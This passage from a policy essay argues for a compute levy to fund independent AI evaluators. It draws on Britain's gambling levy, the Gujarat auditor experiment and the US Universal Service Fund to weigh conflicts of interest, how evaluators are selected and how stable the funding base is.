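Funding for such bodies is harder to cut, but it can still happen. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual budget, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that it needed no money for the next quarter. Later that year, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

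If the separate body is private, it shouldn't belong to an association of AI developers or cloud providers, even if a regulator oversees it. USAC has this kind of structure, in which an association of telephone carriers owns it but the FCC appoints its board and approves its budget.

### Britain's gambling levy

Britain recently tried to separate an industry from the research it pays for. Its gambling regulator used to require companies to give money every year to organizations that researched, prevented or treated gambling harm. The companies decided how much to give and to whom. Much of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that commissioned research and treatment.

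In April 2025, a compulsory levy replaced these payments. The British government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, lists rates from 0.1% to 1.1% of gross gambling yield, which is the amount customers stake minus what they win. Online operators pay the top rate, so an online casino with a yield of £50 million owes £550,000. The regulator collects the levy, which raised just under £120 million in its first round.

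Half of the UK gambling levy is for treatment, 30% for prevention and 20% for research. Focus Gaming News' *UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre* puts the research share at £22.1 million for 2025–26. Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, which chooses projects through independent review, so a casino that dislikes a researcher's findings can no longer give its money to someone else.

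Within months, campaigners complained that the industry still had influence. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) describes a dispute over UKRI's plan for a £10 million research center. The call for applications required partnerships with organizations outside universities and listed industry among the possible partners. Will Prochaska, who runs a campaign against gambling advertising, objected that some research themes focused on gamblers' personal weaknesses instead of the companies' products. UKRI replied that no one had to work with gambling companies, and that it would allow such work only for limited periods and where the research needed it. It revised the call seven times in less than two months.

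Another argument was about researchers' past funding. The anthropologist Rebecca Cassidy said it was good practice to make people who had taken industry money wait five years. John McAlaney, a psychologist, answered that almost every established gambling researcher in Britain had received money from GambleAware, so a ban would leave hardly anyone to do the work. AI evaluation would face a similar choice, because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for or been paid by a developer. Publishing these ties and keeping people away from tests of their former employers seems more workable than a general ban.

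The levy also depends on the government bodies that distribute it. SBC News (2026) reports that GambleAware has closed and that NHS England, which took over the funding of treatment in England, is being dismantled. Charities worry about what will happen to their services. AI has few long-standing evaluators, and it would be a serious loss if one closed during a change of funding, so a compute levy should overlap with the old funding for a year or two.

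### How much independence the levy buys

The levy's supporters would say that collecting it through cloud providers makes evaluators more independent. It does take away the developer's choice of whether to pay, how much and to whom, and there is good evidence that this kind of change can matter. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed amount from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

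The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the central pool achieved by itself. I expect a pool would do little if the factories could still pick their auditors. Collecting the levy through cloud providers matters even less to independence, because evaluators would be just as independent if the IRS billed developers directly and an agency chose the evaluators. Cloud collection has administrative advantages, and a developer angry with its evaluators can't easily withhold one line of a bill for chips it needs. But a tax authority can recover unpaid money anyway.

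**Choosing the evaluators.** Whoever awards the money gains some of the influence over evaluators that the developer gives up. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may prefer lenient evaluators, and one that dislikes a particular developer may prefer harsh ones. It would help to award multi-year grants, publish the reasons for each award and, once there are enough qualified evaluators, assign them to models at random, as in Gujarat.

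Evaluators funded by a levy would still depend on developers' cooperation if access to the models were voluntary. A developer could refuse one evaluator and invite another, and each would know that a harsh report might end its access. Gambling researchers have less of this problem because they can learn a good deal from gamblers without a casino's permission. Evaluators could also come to depend on developers for free use of the models, since thousands of long test runs can be expensive. The levy could pay for the tokens, but only a separate law could compel developers to grant access.

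**When compute spending falls.** A fixed rate would give evaluators a new reason to go easy on developers, even without any threat, because their funding would fall when developers spent less on compute. On the earlier estimate of $150 billion in taxable spending, a rate of 0.067% raises $100 million. A developer spending $70 billion on compute supplies about $47 million of that. If a damning report cost that developer customers and it cut its compute by a fifth, the evaluators would lose more than $9 million a year.

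A rate that adjusts to the evaluators' budget removes this problem, but it can rise even when costs fall if the revenue it is charged on shrinks faster. This happened with the Universal Service Fund. Carriers expected $7.87 billion of chargeable revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to tlp.law's *FCC Announces 2025 Q4 USC Contribution Factor* (2025), and $7.22 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to tlp.law's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q3 Contribution Factor* (2026). The same notices imply that the fund's quarterly costs fell from about $2.15 billion to $2 billion. Yet the rate rose from 38.1% to 38.8%, the figure in the FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026). If revenue had held steady, 34.5% would have been enough. Neenan reports that the rate will reach a record 48.3% in early 2027. It was about 6% in 2000, before Americans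 moved so much of their communication to internet services that don't pay into the fund.

A compute levy could lose its base in a similar way if developers switched from rented chips to their own and the law didn't cover those, but it would start from a far lower rate. With a legal maximum of 0.5%, evaluators would lose no funding until taxable spending fell below $20 billion, a third of the more cautious estimate. At $15 billion, the levy would raise $75 million a year, and a reserve equal to one year's budget could cover the shortfall for four years.
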